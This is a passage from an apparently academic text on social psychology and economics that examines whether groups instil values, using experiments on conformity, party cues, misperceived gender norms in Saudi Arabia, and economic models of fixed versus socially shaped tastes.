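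Each boy then divided points, worth a tenth of a penny each, between other boys known to him only by a code number and a group. He could not give himself any. In one task, the options ran from 7 points for a boy in his own group and 1 for a boy in the other, through 13 for each, to 19 for the boy in his own group and 25 for the other. A boy who wanted the most for his own group would choose the last option, and one who wanted to be fair would choose the middle. Many boys leaned towards fairness, but they also tended to accept fewer points for their own group to keep it ahead of the other.

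The boys may have favoured their own group because each was also receiving points from others and expected boys in his group to favour him in return. Karp and colleagues (1993), in *Raising the Minimum in the Minimal Group Paradigm*, fixed each player's own reward so that nobody could gain from such favours, and the bias disappeared. So a bare label may produce bias because people expect members of their own group to cooperate with each other, rather than because it creates a new attachment.

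Either way, the boys did not acquire a value from their groups, because a group that had existed for an hour, based on a taste for Klee, had no shared values for them to adopt. Membership changed who benefited from values the boys already had, such as fairness and winning. The experiments are therefore evidence about group loyalty, and the theory's claim that people take on the standards of a typical member still needs other evidence.

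An older experiment by Muzafer Sherif, which he and Cantril describe, comes nearer to that. In a completely dark room, a stationary point of light seems to move. Sherif asked seven people to judge how far it moved, each with a partner who was secretly following instructions to answer within a set range. The seven people's judgments shifted towards their partners' answers. The next day, when they judged alone, most were even closer to their partner's range, and five of the seven wrote that their partner had not influenced them.

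After leaving the group, they kept using its standard without noticing where it came from. But the standard concerned a fact, and they had no other way to measure it. When Solomon Asch and a colleague told ten people beforehand that the movement was an illusion, five of them ignored their partner completely. People seem to rely on others most when they can't judge for themselves, and most voters are in that position when they hear about a new bill.

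### Policies with a party label

Cohen (2003), in *Party over Policy*, tested how much a party's endorsement matters by asking American students about two invented welfare plans. The generous plan paid a family with one child almost $800 a month and added full medical insurance, food stamps and college tuition. The harsh one paid $250 and stopped after a year and a half. Some students read only the plan. Others also read that most Democrats in Congress supported it and most Republicans opposed it, or the reverse.

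Without a party label, liberal students preferred the generous plan and conservative students the harsh one. With a label, both groups largely adopted their party's position, even when that meant liberals supporting the harsh plan or conservatives the generous one. The students denied that their party had influenced them, but thought it would influence other people, especially their opponents.

The epiphenomenal claim predicts this kind of result. Once we know a student's party and what the party said, knowing her ideology barely helps us predict her answer. Barber and Pope (2019), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, found something similar outside the laboratory. Donald Trump had at various times taken both liberal and conservative positions on ten issues, including the minimum wage, taxes and abortion. In a survey of about 1,300 Americans in early 2017, Barber and Pope could therefore truthfully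 tell some respondents that he supported the liberal position and others that he supported the conservative one. They told a third group nothing about him.

Republicans followed the cue in either direction. The most responsive people were those who knew little about politics, strong Republicans, those who approved of Trump, and those who called themselves conservative. The last finding is the most surprising, because a commitment to conservative principles should make people *less* willing to accept a liberal policy. Barber and Pope infer that many people who call themselves conservative are describing their party loyalty rather than their principles.

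But a party label can change a voter's opinion of a bill without changing her values. Suppose she believes that the state should help people who can't help themselves, and that nobody should live off others. She can see the harsh plan as cruelty or as a push towards work. If the label leads her to the second view, her opinion on welfare has changed, but she still holds both values. Cohen's last study supports this interpretation, since he found that the label changed what students assumed to be true of the plan and what moral meaning they saw in it. Even if her values stay the same, a party that decides which of them a policy serves has considerable power over what she will support.

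Values may still affect political opinions. Perhaps this woman joined her party because of her values, and now follows it on welfare so she doesn't have to study the subject. Her values would then explain her opinion through her choice of party, and a researcher who held party constant would miss their effect.

### Loyalty or information

A voter might adopt her party's position out of loyalty, or because she thinks the party is a good guide to which policies serve her values. These motives are hard to tell apart because either would lead her to agree with her party.

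Let *q* be the probability, judging by the details alone, that a plan serves what she cares about. Let *t* be her party's reliability, meaning the probability that it backs a plan if the plan serves her values and opposes it if it doesn't. When she learns that the party backs the plan, the probability that it serves her values should become

*qt* / (*qt* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *t*)).

If she can't tell from the details whether the plan is right for her (*q* = 0.5) and thinks her party is right 80 per cent of the time, its endorsement raises the probability that the plan is right for her to 0.8. That gives her good reason to support it, regardless of loyalty. If the details make the plan look almost certainly wrong for her (*q* = 0.05), the same endorsement raises the probability only to 0.17, and she should still oppose it. Her party would have to be right 95 per cent of the time to raise the probability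 to 0.5 in this case.

Cohen's students could read that the harsh plan paid 250 dollars and ended after 18 months. For a liberal, that seems close to the second case, so trust alone doesn't easily explain why so many of them supported it. It still could if the students had little idea what a family needs, or if they assumed that Democrats in Congress knew of some advantage that the report left out.

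The evidence from Barber and Pope is mixed on whether voters follow endorsements for information or out of loyalty. People who know little about politics have the most to learn from an endorsement, so the fact that they respond to one fits the information view. The response of strong Republicans fits loyalty better, though they may simply trust Republican politicians more. Some answers may also be insincere, because people can use a survey to show support for their side without consequences.

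Arguments provide a better way to separate the two. If loyalty stopped people from thinking about a policy, a good argument against their party's position should lose its effect once they learned that position. Bullock (2011), in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate*, found that when people had real information about a policy, it affected their attitudes at least as much as their party's position did, and that party cues did not stop them from thinking about the policy.

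Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) tested the idea on a larger scale in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*. They gave 4,531 Americans messages with arguments and evidence on 24 current issues, and told some of them that Trump or Biden, whichever led their own party, took the opposite view. The design can be written as

attitude = baseline + *m*(message) + *c*(cue) + *i*(message and cue together).

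For example, a message might add 6 points on a 100-point scale and a contrary cue might subtract 9. If people weigh the two separately, those who get both should end up 3 points below the baseline, and *i* is zero. If the cue makes people ignore the message, they should end up 9 points below, and *i* would be about −6.

Tappin and his co-authors found no meaningful sign that partisans ignored messages their leader disagreed with. Leaders' cues changed attitudes, often by more than the messages did, but the messages persuaded people about as much when they knew their leader disagreed as when they didn't know his view. This held across issues and types of voter. It suggests that partisans consider their leader's view alongside other reasons, even if they weigh it heavily.

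The finding limits what one can conclude from Cohen's work. His students followed their party when only the text of the plan weighed against its position, and many of them might have moved back if someone had argued with them. But a loyal voter could also listen to arguments and add a fixed bonus for her own side, so an *i* of zero does not prove that the cue works as information. Like Cohen, Tappin and his co-authors measured opinions about policies, minutes after people had read about them.

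### Whether parties change values too

To learn whether party loyalty reaches deeper than opinions, researchers have to measure principles and party attachment repeatedly in the same people. Goren (2005), in *Party Identification and Core Political Values*, used a national survey that questioned the same Americans in 1992, 1994 and 1996. His method compares two equations,

value(1994) = *a* × value(1992) + *b* × party(1992)

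and

party(1994) = *c* × party(1992) + *d* × value(1992).

If *b* is above zero, Democrats and Republicans who started with the same values have come to hold different ones. If *d* is above zero, people who started in the same party but with different values have moved into different parties.

Goren studied four values: equal opportunity, limited government, traditional family values and moral tolerance. Party attachment was more stable than any of the four. It predicted later changes in all of them except family values, and none of the four predicted later changes in party. Henry and Sears (2009) note that party attachment is also among the most stable of all attitudes in other long surveys.

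This is the best evidence here that a political group can change what its members value, but its scope is limited. American politicians argue about limited government every day, and it is much closer to a policy opinion than to benevolence or security on Schwartz's list. The one principle that party did not change in Goren's study, family values, is arguably the one that people learn earliest and at home. His method also can't rule out a common cause. If a new minister persuaded a congregation first to vote Republican and then, a year later, to distrust the government, the data would look the same as if the party had caused the distrust.

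In *Core Political Values and the Long-Term Shaping of Partisanship*, by contrast, Evans and Neundorf (2020) used panel surveys and found that values about equality and free enterprise shaped party attachment over the long run. The direction of influence may well depend on the country, the period and the value, and it need not run only one way.

### People who choose their groups

Parties can differ simply because of who joins them, much as East and West Germany may have differed because of who fled. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 voters care strongly about equality, and that 400 of them and 100 of the others join the Left party, while the rest join its rival. Then 80 per cent of the Left party's members care strongly about equality, compared with 20 per cent of the rival's, although neither party has influenced anyone.

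Newcomb knew this before he published his book. Hyman quotes a 1937 passage in which Newcomb gave groups the main role in forming attitudes, but thought that personality determines whether someone stays loyal to the groups she was born into and, if not, which groups she moves to.

Wan, Chiu and colleagues (2007), in *Perceived Cultural Importance and Actual Self-Importance of Values in Cultural Identification*, tried to establish the direction in a series of studies. They distinguished the values that members of a culture hold from the values that members *believe* are important in the culture. The two differ somewhat because people can misjudge each other. Students identified more with their university's student culture when they endorsed the values that its members believed were important in it, while endorsing the values that members actually held added little.

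They then followed first-year students through a semester. Those who endorsed the supposedly typical values at the start came to identify more with student culture by the end, but early identification did not predict later changes in values. Goren found the opposite pattern with a broadly similar method. But one semester is short, and new students can hardly take on the values of a culture they don't yet know.

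In an experiment, 83 American students each gave a five-minute speech. Some spoke about enjoying life and true friendship, which other students had rated as most important to the average American. The rest spoke about detachment and moderation, which had been rated least important. Afterwards, the first group identified more with American culture, scoring 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.74 for the second group, after adjusting for how strongly they had identified with it before the speech. The difference is small and only just statistically significant.

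It also made no difference whether students had argued that the values were important or unimportant. Students who had explained that friends are troublesome felt as American as those who had praised them. So the experiment shows that *thinking* about a culture's central values can strengthen people's attachment to it. Wan and colleagues did not measure the students' own values after the speech, so the experiment can't show whether endorsing those values has the same effect.

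Wan and colleagues tested the reverse direction, whether stronger identification changes values, with 112 other students. Half looked at a postcard with a baseball game, a Chevrolet and the first man on the moon, and the other half saw modern art. The American postcard made students think of America (70 per cent mentioned it, against 5 per cent of the others) but did not make them identify with it more strongly, and their values stayed the same. The researchers rightly say that this leaves the question open, since the postcard did not strengthen identification.

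If people choose their groups partly by their values, and the groups then influence those values, a one-way causal explanation will be wrong. Ghiglino and Tabasso (2026) model both effects in *Endogenous Identity in a Social Network*. People in the model keep the same friends but choose an identity, such as being a serious student, and then compare themselves only with friends who share it. An identity becomes more attractive when more friends adopt it, but less attractive when those friends set a standard that is hard to match. One more hard-working friend can therefore lead a struggling student to stop thinking of himself as a serious student and to work less.

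They cite a real case that fits this picture. Carrell, Sacerdote and West used randomly assigned groups of students to estimate how classmates affect each other's results, then designed new groups that, by those estimates, should have helped the weakest students. Those students did worse. Students in the new groups had sorted themselves into smaller circles of people like themselves, so the weak students no longer spent time with the strong classmates who were supposed to help them. Students still had some say in their reference group, even though the researchers chose the groups they were placed in.

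## Saudi husbands who misjudged what other men thought

People who take a group as their standard can still be wrong about what its members think. Early in 2018, only 4 per cent of young married men in a national Saudi survey had a wife who worked outside the home. Yet Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, found that most of these men thought women should be allowed to do so, and that they underestimated how many other men agreed.

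### The experiment in Riyadh

In October 2017, the researchers invited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh, in sessions of about 30. The men in each session came from the same area, and on average each knew 15 of the other 29. All had smartphones and at least some college education, so they were not typical of the whole country. They answered anonymously on their phones, with every other chair turned round so that nobody could see a neighbour's screen.

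Each man said whether he agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, then guessed how many of the others in the room agreed. The most accurate guesser would win a $20 gift card. Eighty-seven per cent agreed, but the average guess was 63 per cent, and 72 per cent of the men guessed too low for their own session.

The researchers then showed a random half of the men how their session had answered. Afterwards, every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches Saudi women with employers. Of the men who saw the results, 32 per cent chose the service, compared with 23 per cent of the others. Seeing the results raised sign-ups from 21 to 34 per cent among men who had not overestimated support, and made no clear difference among men who had. This pattern would be expected if the information worked by correcting men's beliefs about their neighbours,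 but the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

Three to five months later, the researchers questioned 381 of the men again by phone:

| What the husbands reported | Not corrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 6% | 16% |
| Wife had been to an interview for one | 1% | 6% |
| Wife worked outside the home | 7% | 9% |
| Would sign wife up for driving lessons | 65% | 76% |
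| Average guess of support among neighbours | 44% | 57% |

The difference in employment is too small to distinguish from chance. A man who has learned that his neighbours approve may also be more willing to tell an interviewer that his wife is looking for work, which would exaggerate the other differences.

Another experiment measured women's own choices instead of relying on husbands' reports. A survey company offered about 300 women a day's work, either phoning people from home or interviewing them in shopping malls for 20 per cent more pay. It told a randomly chosen group of them that 82 per cent of young married men supported women working outside the home. This raised the share who chose the mall from 18 to about 33 per cent, and the share who turned up there from 15 to about 26 per cent.

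Learning about the job market, as Meluzzi's Italian students did from their classmates, is probably not the main explanation for the husbands' response. They could have inferred from other men's approval that more firms were hiring women, but the correction had little effect on their estimates of how many firms had separate sections for women.

### How a norm survives without much support

Suppose a man would be happy for his wife to take a job but thinks many of his neighbours would look down on him for it. She stays at home, and he avoids the subject. His neighbours see her at home and hear no complaint, so they assume he approves. If they are all in the same position, they mislead one another, and the neighbourhood looks conservative although hardly anyone in it is. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance.

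The man's mistake can change what he does without changing what he values. Say that his wife's job is worth 3 units to him, and that the disapproval of all his neighbours would cost him 10. If a share *g* of them support women working, he expects to pay 10(1 − *g*), so he will favour the job when

3 > 10(1 − *g*),

which means when *g* is above 70 per cent. If he guesses 63 per cent, like the average man in Riyadh, he expects a cost of 3.7 and prefers her to stay at home. If he learns that the figure is 87 per cent, the cost falls to 1.3 and he is in favour.

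Strictly defined, pluralistic ignorance requires most people to think that the majority disagrees with them. The average man in the hotel knew that most of the others agreed with him, but underestimated how many. This error could still matter, as the calculation shows, because a man may give in to the disapproval of a third of his neighbours. The later guesses about whole neighbourhoods fit the strict definition better, since men who had not received the correction put support at only 44 per cent.

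The mistake seems to persist partly because men rarely discuss the subject. In a 2020 survey of 703 married men, those who very rarely discussed it with male friends and relatives underestimated support by 40 percentage points, while those who discussed it very often underestimated it by only 4. But men may instead keep quiet because they think others disagree.

The men's misjudgment of their neighbours can't fully explain why so few wives worked outside the home. Even among the men who saw their session's results, two thirds chose five dollars over the job service. Many of their wives already worked from home, and some may not have wanted another job. It is also easy for a man to agree that women should be *allowed* to work, and he can do so sincerely while wanting his own wife to stay with the children.

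Alkhuzam, Incekara-Hafalir and Wang (2023), in *A Family of Norms*, found evidence of this second attitude among 477 students at a university in Riyadh. Like the husbands, the students underestimated the overwhelming support for women working outside the home. Yet only 14 per cent of the men and 23 per cent of the women disagreed that family life suffers when a mother has a full-time job. Students estimated this low support for working mothers roughly correctly or overestimated it.

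Alkhuzam and colleagues then showed half of the students how widely their peers supported women's right to work, but this did not change the students' own opinions about working mothers or their expectations about their future work. Male students became more inclined to think that their peers believed a small child suffers when its mother works. The students were mostly unmarried and answered questions about family life as well as work, so this isn't a close repetition of the Riyadh experiment. Still, it suggests that correcting a misjudged norm will do little where people actually hold a related value that favors the same behavior as that norm.

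### Sixty countries and fifty villages

Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues put similar questions to 66,214 people in 60 countries for *How Are Gender Norms Perceived?* (2024). On average, 91 per cent supported women's freedom to work outside the home, and most men supported it in every country. But people underestimated men's support by 29 percentage points on average and women's by 13. In Tanzania and Turkey, more than 80 per cent of men were in favour, but people believed only a minority were.

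Such errors can arise even if nobody hides an opinion. When 91 per cent of people agree, there is far more room to guess too low than too high. If everyone guessed halfway between the truth and 50 per cent, they would guess 70 when the true figure was 90, and 40 when it was 30. The answers to another question, about giving women priority for leadership positions, partly fit this pattern. People underestimated support in most countries but overestimated it in 20, typically the more gender-equal ones, where support was lower.

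Stereotypes also play a part. Canadians believed that almost 70 per cent of women favoured giving women priority, when only a minority did. People merely hedging towards the middle would not have guessed so high. Bursztyn and colleagues conclude that people around the world give too much weight to minority views and exaggerate the differences between men and women. In a newer abstract of the study, on the Norwegian School of Economics page *How Are Gender Norms Perceived?* (2023), they also report that both actual and perceived support are associated with women's employment. This is a correlation, and people may infer approval from seeing women at work.

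National averages can hide places where people judge the local norm about right. For *Intricate Dawn or Window for Rapid, Transformative Change?*, Iversen, Barooah and colleagues (2026) questioned men and women from 903 households in 50 villages in north-west Bangladesh. Villagers strongly supported women earning money at home but were much less favourable to their working outside it. They often misjudged each other's views, but the average errors were small. People with liberal views tended to overestimate how many others shared them, the opposite of the Saudi husbands' mistake. Iversen and colleagues conclude that inexpensive efforts to correct people's beliefs about each other are not an effective policy there.

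A much larger test is under way in India. J-PAL's *The Impact of Correcting Men's Misperceptions of Beliefs about Gender* describes a randomised trial with 25,000 married couples, testing how corrections affect women's employment and how couples use their time.

### Kuran and the sudden collapse of norms

The husbands in the example kept quiet, but people can also say the opposite of what they think, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. A man who praises stay-at-home wives because his boss is listening is falsifying his preference, even if he knows how many of his colleagues secretly disagree. Preference falsification often leads to pluralistic ignorance, which is a mistake about what other people think. Bursztyn and colleagues mention the late Soviet regime as an example, since many people opposed it but believed that others supported it.

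In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), Kuran argues that someone deciding what to say in public considers what it will achieve, how it will affect her reputation, and how much she minds being dishonest. One voice rarely changes the outcome, so she usually weighs only her reputation against her discomfort with lying. Opposition becomes safer as more people join it, so each person has a threshold, the amount of visible opposition at which she will stop pretending.

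On a hypothetical street, ten husbands all privately want their wives to have jobs. One will act on that wish even if nobody else does. Two will act once they see two others do it, and the remaining seven need to see 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 others respectively. The first man's wife takes a job, but no other husband acts, because each needs to see at least two others act first.

Now suppose one of the two men with a threshold of 2 becomes a little braver, perhaps because a disapproving uncle moves away, and his threshold falls to 1. He follows the first man in letting his wife work. Two wives now have jobs, which is enough for the other man with a threshold of 2. His wife becomes the third, and so on until all ten wives are working. Only one man's threshold has changed, but a visitor who came back after a year might think the whole street had acquired new values.

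In the earlier conformist model, sharing collapsed once it fell below a tipping point because children learned to want something else. On Kuran's account, though, a norm can collapse without anyone's wants changing. Such collapses are hard to predict because people hide their thresholds along with their opinions. The new consensus may be no more sincere than the old one, since people who really preferred the old order now have reason to pretend they never liked it.

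The correction in the Riyadh experiment influenced some men, but the researchers did not find that their example set off a chain reaction among their neighbours, so the experiment is not an example of such a collapse. Women's participation in the Saudi labour force rose quickly, from 17.4 per cent in 2017 to 23.2 per cent in 2019, according to Alkhuzam and colleagues, but in the same years the government was reforming the labour market and relaxing the segregation of men and women. Rapid change alone is not evidence of falsification. Iversen and colleagues found that some views in rural Bangladesh changed radically between 2021 and 2023, with both progressive shifts and backlashes.

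### What Asch's subjects said and what they saw

Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s are the best-known demonstration that people will say things they don't believe. A student sat in a group and had to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth. People working alone almost never got it wrong. But the others in the group were working for Asch, and on most rounds they all gave the same wrong answer aloud before the student's turn. On those rounds, students went along with the group a little over a third of the time, and about three quarters did so at least once.

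When students heard the group but wrote their own answers privately, they made far fewer errors. This suggests that most of those who went along in public had seen the lines correctly and did not want to stand out, although some told Asch afterwards that they had come to think the group must be right. Most of Sherif's subjects in the dark room kept their partner's standard even when they judged alone, but they had no way to check it, unlike Asch's students, who could see the lines for themselves.

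Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader repeated Asch's experiment with 210 people in Switzerland in *The Power of Social Influence* (2023). Their subjects gave the group's wrong answer 33 per cent of the time, close to Asch's figure, and 25 per cent of the time when they were paid for being right. So the effect is not limited to American students of the 1950s. When the experiment used political statements, people went along with the group 38 per cent of the time.

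The political result is harder to interpret than the one with the lines. We can be fairly sure that someone who calls a short line long doesn't believe it, but someone who agrees with five strangers about a policy may be complying or may have decided that they have a point. Only a private answer, preferably given some time later, could show which.

### Culture as what people think others believe

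If people act on what they expect others to think, people in two countries could behave differently while privately wanting the same things. Wan, Chiu and colleagues had found that students identified with their university's culture when they held the values that its members *believed* were important in it. *Culture as Common Sense* (Zou, Chiu and colleagues, 2009) examined established differences between cultures, such as whether people explain events by pointing to individuals or to groups. People's beliefs about what most of their compatriots thought accounted for these differences about as well as their own views did.

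People's own views tend to match what they believe others think, so the researchers also ran an experiment with people who knew two cultures well. When participants were reminded of one culture, their judgments followed what they thought was the common view in it. The same person could think in ways typical of either culture, depending on whose consensus she had in mind. This is evidence that culture can influence people through their beliefs about what others think, though it concerns habits of judgment more than lasting standards.

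The Association for Psychological Science's *The WEIRD Science of Culture, Values, and Behavior* reports a more practical example that Chiu gave at a 2017 conference. Most Chinese people in his research did not want to live in a corrupt society. But they expected most others to pay a doctor for faster treatment, and most said they would do so themselves. A poll showing that everyone dislikes corruption would not necessarily help them, because someone who refuses to pay will still wait longer if everyone else pays.

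Part of what looks like a value produced by a group is therefore an expectation about the group. Private opinion still predicted the husbands' choices, which seems to count against the epiphenomenal claim, even though many of them held a value that had little effect on how they lived. Among the men who received no correction, 11 per cent of those who opposed women working outside the home signed their wives up, compared with an implied figure of about 25 per cent of those who supported it. These men all belonged to the same broad group, so their opinions helped predict their choices in a way that group membership alone could not. However, opponents also guessed that fewer others were in favour, so part of the difference may come from expectations.

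The correction raised sign-ups among opponents by about 11 percentage points, at least as much as in the whole sample. If it only freed men to act on values they already held, it should have had little effect on opponents. There were only 65 of them, so the increase could easily be chance. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that the correction may have persuaded some opponents, or that they may have kept their opinion but signed up to protect their reputation. The researchers did not ask for the men's opinions again afterwards, so they could not tell which.

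### How private a private answer is

These findings depend on the men's anonymous answers being sincere, but the men might have wanted to sound modern to the researchers. To check, the researchers gave a national sample a list of statements and asked only how many they agreed with. Half of the men, chosen at random, got three statements about the labour market, and the other half got the same three plus the one about women. The difference between the two groups' averages gives the share of men who support the added statement, without revealing which men do. For example, averages of 1.9 for the short list and 2.7 for the long one would mean that 80 per cent supported it. The actual estimate was also 80 per cent, almost the same as the 82 per cent who agreed when the researchers asked the men with the short list directly.

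The check in the 60-country study is weaker. Some people guessed how many others would *say* they agreed, and others guessed how many would *truly* agree, and the two sets of guesses were nearly the same. Bursztyn and colleagues reason that people who disguise their own views would expect others to do so too. But in Kuran's account, people often take each other's public statements at face value, so the test would miss the falsification it was meant to detect.

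Even a man's honest, anonymous answer can come from a group, because he formed his opinions among his family, teachers and friends. His private support for women's work may have come from college or television, just as his fear of disapproval came from his neighbors. So a gap between his private and public answers shows that he thinks something he won't admit to, but not that he formed that opinion independently of his society.

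The gap doesn't have to last. A man who keeps his wife at home for twenty years to please the neighbours may find it easier to decide he was right than to admit he was afraid, as Festinger's theory of dissonance would predict. His wife may stop wanting the job she could not have, which philosophers call an adaptive preference. Both would then truthfully tell a survey that they believe in the arrangement. Their son, who never heard either of them question it, might grow up valuing it without ever feeling any pressure to.

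## Stigler and Becker's proposal of one fixed set of tastes

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed that tastes neither change capriciously nor differ much between people. They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. On this view, a son who values having a wife at home could have identical tastes to a father who only put up with the arrangement. The son might want it because he never learned to cook.

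Their title is a Latin saying that there is no arguing about tastes. Economists usually took it to mean that discussion ends once a disagreement comes down to taste. Stigler and Becker thought this let economists give up too early. An economist could attribute any difference between Italians and Swedes to "different tastes", but others can check an explanation based on prices, incomes or experience. Dold (2022), in *Methodological Individualism in Behavioral Economics*, quotes a similar defence from Becker, who said that assuming stable preferences keeps analysts from inventing a shift in preferences whenever a prediction fails.

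Stigler and Becker described the claim that tastes are alike as an assertion about the world that cannot be directly proved. They asked economists to judge it by how much it explains.

### The music lover and the heroin user

The economist Alfred Marshall observed that the more good music people hear, the more they are likely to want. Stigler and Becker attributed this apparent change in tastes to growing skill. They argued that people want "music appreciation" rather than hours at concerts for their own sake. People produce this appreciation themselves from time and skill, and they become more skilled as they listen. Appreciation has no market price, so the cost of producing a unit of it is called its "shadow price".

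Suppose a woman could earn $20 in each hour that she spends listening. At first an hour gives her one unit of appreciation, which therefore costs her $20. After a year of practice, an hour gives her two units, at $10 each. She will now consume more appreciation, just as she might buy more bread if its price fell by half. If she wants four times as much, she will spend twice as many hours listening. If she wants only 1.4 times as much, her hours will fall by 30 per cent, because she now gets more out of each one. (She may also listen a lot when she is young as an investment in her later enjoyment.)

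Heroin works the other way round, because each dose reduces the euphoria that later doses can produce. If a dose comes to produce half as much euphoria as before, the price of euphoria doubles. A user who responds weakly to the price might still want 70 per cent as much euphoria as before, which would take 1.4 times as much heroin. He takes more heroin and gets less euphoria, although his tastes haven't changed.

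Some evidence fits the account of music. *Demand* (2011), a survey of research on why people consume culture, cites Italian data in which people who took part in musical activities listened to all kinds of music, while others mostly kept to popular music. But people who already love music are also more likely to take up the violin. Stigler and Becker said they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart. Part of the answer may be that the company people keep affects what they first try, even if their tastes are identical.

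Stigler and Becker explained custom in much the same way. Gathering information and making decisions takes effort, so a habit can be more efficient than thinking afresh each time. When a country changes permanently, old people may keep to their customs because they have spent decades learning skills that suit the old conditions and have few years left to benefit from new ones. Young people adapt faster, even if they want the same things. This is another possible explanation for the finding that political attitudes harden with age, but it is more convincing for farming than for politics, since voting for another party doesn't require new skills.

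### Other people as an input

Becker first included other people in the utility function for particular cases, such as employers who care about the race or religion of the people they hire. Three years before the article on tastes, *A Theory of Social Interactions* (Becker, 1974) offered a general treatment. A person who wants distinction, for example, needs the good opinion of others, and can influence that opinion by working hard, giving to charity or having a beautiful house.

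Let *R* be the respect a man enjoys. Some of it, *D*, comes from his social environment without any effort on his part, and he produces the rest, *h*, himself, so

*R* = *D* + *h*.

If he has an income of 100 and a unit of respect costs 2, then 30 units of free respect are worth 60 to him. Becker called the sum of the two, here 160, the man's "social income". If the man's utility is his other consumption multiplied by his respect, he does best by dividing his social income equally between them. He then consumes 80 and has 40 units of respect, paying 20 for the 10 units that weren't free.

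Then his neighbours start wearing a new fashion, and he looks dowdy next to them. If his free respect falls from 30 units to 20, his social income falls to 140. He now consumes 70 and has 35 units of respect, 15 of which he has to pay for. His spending on respect has risen from 20 to 30, perhaps on the same clothes his neighbours are wearing. His utility function hasn't changed, though an observer might conclude that he has acquired their taste for fashion.

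Stigler and Becker used this model to argue that people want social distinction from fashion, and that this desire stays the same while styles change. The model also explains why people feel forced to follow fashions they would rather do without, since one person's gain in distinction usually lowers someone else's.

In Becker's model, the larger the share of social income that comes from the environment, the more a person's welfare depends on the attitudes of others rather than on the person's own earnings. Becker thought that people who emphasise the environment and its punishments naturally see little room for individuals to make important choices. In *Accounting for Tastes*, he later grouped these influences into two stocks, personal capital from a person's own past experience and social capital from the influence of others.

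### Identity as a term, and functions that society changes

The person Becker describes wants respect in general, and his own identity makes no difference to him. In 2000, the economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton proposed a model in which people place themselves and others in social categories, such as "woman" or "soldier", and each category has prescriptions for how its members should behave. A person's utility then depends partly on her sense of self, which suffers when she breaks the prescriptions for her own category.

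Ghiglino and Tabasso use a function of this kind in their model of people who choose an identity and then an action. Suppose the action is how hard a student works. If he has no friends with the same identity, the part of his utility that depends on his effort is

*x* − *x*²/(2*w*) − (γ/2)(*x* − *v*)²,

where *x* is his effort, *w* his ability, *v* the effort that his identity prescribes and γ the weight he gives to the prescription. The best choice is *x* = *w*(1 + γ*v*)/(1 + γ*w*). With an ability of 10 and no concern for identity, he puts in 10 units of effort. If γ is 0.1 and he sees himself as a serious student, with a prescribed effort of 16, he puts in 13. If he sees himself as a rebel, with a prescribed effort of 4, he puts in 7. He is equally able in all three cases.

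This function is still fixed in one sense, because a single formula covers the serious student and the rebel. But unlike Becker's account of respect, it implies that the student would work harder as a serious student even if nobody were watching, because the prescription applies to how he sees himself.

Other economists drop the fixed function and assume that society can change what people want. Bowles treats preferences as endogenous, and in other models parents pass on values to their children. Hoff and Stiglitz (2015), in *Striving for Balance in Economics*, call such a person an "enculturated actor", whose preferences and ways of thinking depend on the social settings she has grown used to.

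In Becker's account, people have the same wants everywhere but face different conditions. In Akerlof and Kranton's, people always want to live up to an identity, and society supplies the identities. In the enculturation account, culture changes what people want. These three accounts are surprisingly hard to tell apart by watching what people do.

### Two people who make the same offer

Ana has 100 coins to divide with a stranger, who has to accept whatever she gives. She likes money but dislikes giving less than people around her normally give. If *x* is her offer and *n* is the local norm, she maximises

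(100 − *x*) − 2·max(0, *n* − *x*).

The first part is what she keeps, and the second subtracts two points for every coin her offer is below the norm. If the norm is 40, she gets 70 − 20 = 50 points from offering 30, 60 from offering 40, and 50 from offering 50. Each extra coin she offers reduces the first part by one point, but until she reaches the norm it also reduces the penalty by two. She therefore offers exactly 40, and in general *n*.

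Berta lives in the same town and has made 40 her own standard. She maximises

(100 − *x*) − 2·max(0, 40 − *x*),

and also offers 40. As long as both women stay where they are and the norm stays the same, no number of such games will reveal a difference between them. This is one more reason why the offers in the fifteen small-scale societies can't tell us whether the players had internalised anything.

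If both women move to a town where the norm is 25, Ana will offer 25 and Berta will still offer 40. This seems to show that Berta acquired a standard of her own from the society they left, while Ana treated its norm only as a fact to take into account.

However, a defender of fixed tastes can add place of upbringing to the list of inputs. Let *m* be the norm where a person grew up, and let *s*, between 0 and 1, be the weight that her upbringing still has. Then everyone might maximise

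(100 − *x*) − 2·max(0, *r* − *x*), where *r* = *sm* + (1 − *s*)*n*.

This describes Ana when *s* is 0 and Berta when *s* is 1. Someone with *s* at 0.3 would offer 29.5 in the new town, which is between the old norm and the new one. Migrants' opinions about redistribution roughly follow this pattern. The defender can say that all three people have the same tastes, and that *s* depends on experience, such as how many years a person spent in her home town.

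If society changes a person's utility function, an economist can always write a larger function that includes society as an input and never changes. So if anything may count as an input, the claim that tastes are fixed doesn't rule out any behaviour. Postlewaite (2010), in *Social Norms and Preferences*, similarly argues that assuming rational self-interest puts no restrictions on what people do unless economists also restrict what may be in their interest.

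Stigler and Becker did restrict the inputs by requiring experience to work through changes in prices and incomes. This gives their theory real content in the case of music, where a trained listener gets more out of an hour. The theory is strained in Berta's case, because she needs no skill to offer 25 coins instead of 40. One could say that her upbringing raised the price of offering less, but that price would be her own discomfort at treating someone badly, which most people would call a value.

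Whether everyone has the same underlying tastes is therefore partly a question of notation. But Ana and Berta behave differently after the move whichever notation we use, and by Bowles's test, Berta is the one who has internalised the standard.

### Deep preferences and observed ones

Clara, a third woman in the town who offers 40 coins, cares only about money. She offers that much because her neighbours hear about every offer and make life unpleasant for anyone who gives too little. Postlewaite distinguishes the "deep" preferences a person has when her choice won't trigger any response from others from the "reduced-form" preferences we observe when it will. In his own example, he would rather stay at home and watch Oprah Winfrey, but he goes to work because his employer pays him only if he does.

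Internalised preferences count as deep. Postlewaite, for example, doesn't take a pen from a colleague's desk even when he is sure nobody would catch him, because he would feel bad about himself. He supposes that his mother's approval and disapproval trained him to react this way, and that he still does even though she no longer checks.

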